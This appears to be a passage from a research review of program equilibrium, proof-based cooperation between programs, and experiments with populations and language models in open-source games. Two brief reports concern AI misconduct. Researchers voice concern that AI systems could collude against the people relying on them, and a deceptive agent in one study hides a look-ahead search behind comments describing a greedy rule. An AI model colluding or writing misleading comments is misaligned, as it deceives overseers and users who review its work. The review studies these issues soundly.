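Open Problem 4 is whether two DUPOCs can run on an ordinary computer and finish with mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues conjecture that this is possible if the programs search for proofs more cleverly than in alphabetical order. They also ask how much the two implementations can differ and still cooperate.

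*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that can cooperate without proofs. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, they run nested simulations of each other until one cooperates at random. Every level above copies that cooperation, so both programs are certain to cooperate. The nesting is on average about 1/ε levels deep, or around a hundred levels when ε = 0.01.

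Oesterheld had criticised proof search for taking exponential time. Critch and colleagues reply that the designer can choose the order of the search. If the first string that each DUPOC checks is a proof that the two cooperate, both finish in a fraction of a second, and the bounded Löb theorem still applies. When interviewing Oesterheld, Filan said that the proof takes the same amount of computation however small ε is, while simulation takes more as ε shrinks. Oesterheld agreed that the extra simulation is wasteful, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise a matching opponent and skip the nested calls.

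Both shortcuts depend on someone having anticipated the opponent. A search that starts with the right proof is fast because its designer already found the proof for that pair of programs. Critch and colleagues accept that faster verification leaves less freedom in how to write the programs. With an unfamiliar opponent, simulation has an advantage because it only needs to run the code. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

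Oesterheld told Filan that the two kinds of program cooperate with each other, so designers may not have to agree on one approach. In the simplest example, CIMCIC can prove that if it cooperates, the simulating program does too, since that program either cooperates at random or copies CIMCIC. So CIMCIC cooperates, and so does the simulating program.

The Lean work doesn't settle Problem 4, because Duclaux and colleagues prove, without running the programs, what they would do. An AI agent found the Lean proof for many pairs, which suggests that automated search can handle this kind of reasoning. But those proofs are about the programs' proof system, while DUPOC needs a proof in that system, written out in full and short enough to find.

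Barasz and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that computes the results of games between programs with unlimited proof searches, fast enough to run tournaments among dozens. Critch and colleagues would like it to report how long a proof each program needs (Problem 8), which requires a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths (Problem 7). As a start, Levine asks a smaller question. Given a k-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P", how long must the shortest proof of P be? An answer with explicit constants would cover games like DUPOC against its copy. For PrudentBot, we would also need to know how long it takes to prove that a search fails.

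### The ten problems in December 2026

| Problem | Question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can a proof that refers to itself as a whole establish Löb's theorem? | Open; Payor's lemma is related but needs a stronger premise |
| 2 | When will a population containing DUPOCs come to reward cooperation that is easy to verify? | Open in general; simulations cover small sets of programs |
| 3 | DUPOC against CUPOD | (D,C) for every k in a symmetric proof system; open for others |
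| 4 | Can two DUPOCs run on an ordinary computer? | Open |
| 5 | CUPOD against CIMCIC | Open; at least as hard as bounded consistency |
| 6 | DUPOC against DIMCID | Solved: (D,D) for large k |
| 7 | A provability logic that tracks proof lengths | Open |
| 8 | A program that computes the proof lengths needed | Open |
| 9 | A bounded PrudentBot | Exists, but may not cooperate with its own copy |
| 10 | CDEBot, for a game with three actions | Open |

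## Evidence on institutions, populations and AI systems

The theorems concern programs that search for formal proofs, but Critch and colleagues also draw conclusions about companies, populations of competing agents and AI systems that learn. They support their conclusions about companies mostly by analogy. Researchers have now run experiments on populations and AI systems, and the results support some of the claims better than others.

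### Institutions that open their books

Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions with DUPOC-like cultures, each of which will cooperate once it knows that the other is going to. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel and write down what they find. The institutions then sign a "cooperative affidavit" with the inspection records attached. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

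1. This document and its records are a self-evident, self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read it, so each can tell that the other will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies make it cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Therefore both will cooperate.

The affidavit states a fact that the institutions' existing policies make true, and signing it only triggers those policies. It isn't a contract and adds no penalty for defecting. The institutions do most of the work beforehand, when they adopt the policies and inspect each other.

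Line 1 is weak for the same reason as the first line of the proof in Open Problem 1: it asserts its own validity. Two DUPOCs don't need that line because an ordinary proof of their cooperation exists and their code makes them look for it. A board of directors has no instruction to look for such a proof, so it could read the records, see that each side is waiting for the other, and reasonably conclude that neither will act.

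CUPOD-like institutions face the opposite risk. They cooperate as long as they understand each other too poorly to predict defection. Greater transparency may let them predict it, and that prediction then leads them to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings, intentionally or not, should first consider moving from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies.

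The results for pairs of programs support this advice, at least where the (D,C) outcome for DUPOC against CUPOD holds. With the payoffs used so far, switching from CUPOD to DUPOC raises an institution's payoff from 0 to 2 if the other side is DUPOC, and from 1 to 3 if it is CUPOD. But these results are for large k. When k is too small for either side to prove anything, two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect, so institutions that switch long before they become transparent may lose the cooperation they already had.

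Critch and colleagues cite research from social psychology, education, management and economics as evidence that such prophecies occur among people. Currency crises are one example. If enough investors expect a currency to fall, their selling can make it fall. Critch and colleagues also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who thought the crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence for this than some researchers had argued. He wrote that it is very hard to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable.

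Even an undisputed example would only show that a belief can bring about what it predicts. In the usual account of a self-fulfilling crisis, both panic and calm are possible, and expectations determine which occurs. Löb's theorem gives a stronger result, that only one outcome is possible and the programs can derive it from their code. To support the affidavit, one would want cases where institutions cooperated *because* they had inspected each other, along with similar pairs that had not inspected each other, but Critch and colleagues offer no such cases.

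### Nash equilibrium and the choice between outcomes

Critch and colleagues also argue that ordinary game theory already assumes a good deal of openness. In a game played only once, a player has reason to follow a Nash equilibrium only if they expect the others to, which depends in turn on what the others expect, and so on. Perhaps the players settle their expectations by talking, with or without a mediator. By then they understand each other fairly well, and Critch and colleagues ask why they wouldn't use the same channel to reveal commitments. They could adopt DUPOC-like policies, show them to each other and do better than the Nash equilibrium.

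This is plausible for firms and software that can change their own rules. But a player can often predict what another will do without seeing how they decide. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the clearest case, defection dominates, so a player can predict it from the payoff table alone.

Revealing commitments makes (C,C) available as an equilibrium but doesn't remove (D,D), since two DefectBots are still in program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the same is true of any Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise, however much or little the programs can learn about each other. In both cases, each program always plays its equilibrium action, whatever it reads about the other.

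It also doesn't settle which good outcome the players should aim for. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that conditional commitments solve Prisoner's Dilemmas, because both sides agree on the outcome they want to reach. Bargaining is harder because several outcomes are better than conflict and each side prefers a different one.

The problem can arise even in the Prisoner's Dilemma if programs may randomise. Suppose the first program always cooperates and the second cooperates three times in four. The first designer gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 2.25. The second designer prefers this outcome to (C,C), but both do better than under mutual defection, so by Tennenholtz's folk theorem designers can sustain it too.

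A designer with such a demand may not want a program that reads and adapts. If the other side is going to adapt, a player does better by committing first and ignoring the other side's commitment. DiGiovanni's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If neither driver's choice depends on the other's, they are back in the original game and may crash. The argument from Nash equilibrium shows at most that players *could* make themselves readable, not that they have any reason to read each other.

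### Populations that contain DUPOC

Competition might favour cooperation where openness alone does not. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it rewards only cooperation that is *legible*, or easy to verify. It defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. DUPOC also cooperates with a wide range of programs that themselves reward legible cooperation. Critch and colleagues suggest that a few DUPOCs could therefore have a powerful effect on a population. In Open Problem 2, they ask under what conditions every member would come to reward legible cooperation.

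Duclaux and colleagues tested a small version of this. They used CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that simulate their opponents:

- TitForTatBot does whatever the opponent does to CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does to DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates with those that cooperate with CooperateBot or with an auxiliary program that mirrors its opponent.

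Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator lost 1. The outcomes came from the Lean proofs, except for DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot, which depend on the bounded consistency problem. For the main results, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proofs DUPOC needs in those two pairings are too long. Under that assumption, DBot and EBot cooperate with DUPOC, but DUPOC can't verify that they will, so it defects.

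Critch, Dennis and Russell found three groups of equilibria, in which mutual cooperation occurs with probability 1, 11/18 and 0, respectively. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot and OBot exploits TitForTatBot, so if DUPOC's share fell below 1/9, one of these exploiters would score more than the 2 points a player gets from mutual cooperation.

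Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibrium a population would reach by drawing 1,000 random starting mixtures of programs and letting each program's share grow whenever it earned more than the average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one, with a final share ranging from about 15% to 100%. In 955 runs it coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, because all three cooperate with each other and earn the same.

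The result depends only a little on the choice of programs. Removing CUPOD changed nothing. Adding two "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one (DUPOC for one troll, CUPOD for the other), lowered the share of populations reaching full cooperation to 97.5%. The troll aimed at DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. Adding CIMCIC and DIMDID as well brought the share back to 100%. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the two unsettled pairs, the share was 95.9%.

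This is good evidence that DUPOC can stabilise cooperation among a handful of known programs, but it is only a partial answer to Open Problem 2. TitForTatBot survives in most runs, although it doesn't reward legible cooperation as such. It defects against DBot, whose cooperation with it is easy to check. The simulations also add no new programs as they run, and proof search doesn't reduce a program's payoff. If it did, CooperateBot would get a higher payoff than DUPOC in a cooperative population and could spread until there were enough CooperateBots for DefectBot to exploit.

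### Chance and partial knowledge

Critch and colleagues argue that their results don't depend on the rigidity of logic. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a probabilistic DUPOC, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. It cooperates with probability q if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies reach (C,C) with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, each copy defects at most 10% of the time, so at least one defects at most 20% of the time, and both cooperate with probability at least 0.8. If their random choices are independent, the bound rises to 0.9², or 0.81.

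Critch and colleagues cite this theorem when they suggest that institutions which see each other imperfectly might still cooperate in a single encounter. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because its programs randomise their actions but still read each other's complete code.

Duclaux and colleagues varied the information programs receive about their opponents. Instead of the opponent's code, each program receives a list of the eight possible opponents with a probability for each. Programs more similar to the true opponent, in either behaviour or code structure, get higher probabilities. The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from this list would remove on average. Each program computes what it would do against each candidate, and cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability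 at least equal to a second number, its caution.

When caution is 0.8, transparency is 0.47 and similarity is measured by behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection. When transparency rises to 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium, in steps of 0.01.

| Caution | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
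|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program with caution 1 needs certainty, so only full transparency will do.

The sharp jumps probably result largely from the decision rule, which switches from D to C as soon as a total crosses a fixed line. Under the opposite assumption about the unsettled pairs, there is no longer a single threshold, and Duclaux and colleagues don't claim one. The design also has a problem. The true opponent always has the highest probability on the list, so a program that picked the top entry would identify its opponent at any transparency above 0. The experiment therefore measures how these cautious programs behave, and cleverer ones might need much less transparency. Duclaux and colleagues worry about the same effect in AI systems, which might use what they know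 about one another to collude against the people relying on them.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Critch and colleagues think that systems that don't write formal proofs could also behave as the theorems predict if they have three abilities. The first is to represent numbers and computable functions, and to use abbreviations. The second is to derive beliefs from other beliefs. The third is to treat those derivations as objects and refer to how much time or space they take. These abilities make any reasoner more powerful, so Critch and colleagues see some reason to expect them in highly general AI.

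Besides these abilities, the argument for DUPOC needs the premise that the program *will* cooperate if it finds the proof. This premise follows from the program's code. If a system only usually acts on its conclusions, its opponent has a weaker premise to reason from.

Early attempts to have ordinary programs analyse each other went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers did not use their opponents' code and played at random.

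Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in it with meaningless strings.

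They then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. The programs played ten matches of ten rounds each, and between matches each side could study the other's last program and write a new one. The programs could also read the opponent's current code during play, which they did most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs settled on simple reciprocal rules, such as copying the opponent's previous move.

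Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave some agents cooperative instructions, told others that they could deceive, and told the rest only to maximise their score. They then simulated competition between the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the score-maximisers took over. One deceptive agent planned to hide a look-ahead search behind comments describing a simple greedy rule. Such comments might mislead a reader that relies on judgment, though they can't mislead a proof checker.

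In a separate test, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compare the two source codes and cooperate if they are similar. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. This method looks like Tennenholtz's copy-matching without the requirement that the programs be identical, but the prompt also suggested falling back on rules such as tit-for-tat. Because the games were repeated, programs could cooperate by reacting to past moves without analyzing any code. None of these experiments therefore tests the one-shot cooperation that the theorems describe.

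In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use language models in a similar way, to read an opponent's code and repeatedly improve a program that responds to it. They present this as a relaxation of formal verification. They tested it on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, which provide little evidence about how such programs behave when they could gain by defecting.

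Glass's experiment has no repeated play. Each strategy is a short document in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units. A language model reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's to decide whether the dictator splits the units equally or keeps them all. Each player takes both roles, which gives the encounter the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glass values money on a logarithmic scale, so a player gains about five times as much utility from receiving a share as it loses by giving one.

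Nine strategies played all 81 combinations, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. Always sharing earned 48.08 and always taking 40.43. Always taking scored low partly because seven of the nine strategies were conditional, and all seven refused to share with it. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the judge on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

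Universal taking is still a Nash equilibrium in this game. Glass replies that a sensible author wouldn't choose always taking, because one of the conditional strategies never earns less and sometimes earns more. An author who thinks they might face any of the nine strategies should prefer that conditional one. This is a fair answer to the objection about mutual defection, but, as Glass acknowledges, it holds only for a given list of strategies.

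None of this cooperation depended on Löb-style reasoning. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did no formal verification, and the programs they describe relied on past moves or on patterns in the opponent's text. In Glass's tournament, the match between Mirror and Mirror is closest to the original puzzle, because both sharing and taking are consistent with the two documents. All three judging models chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategies.
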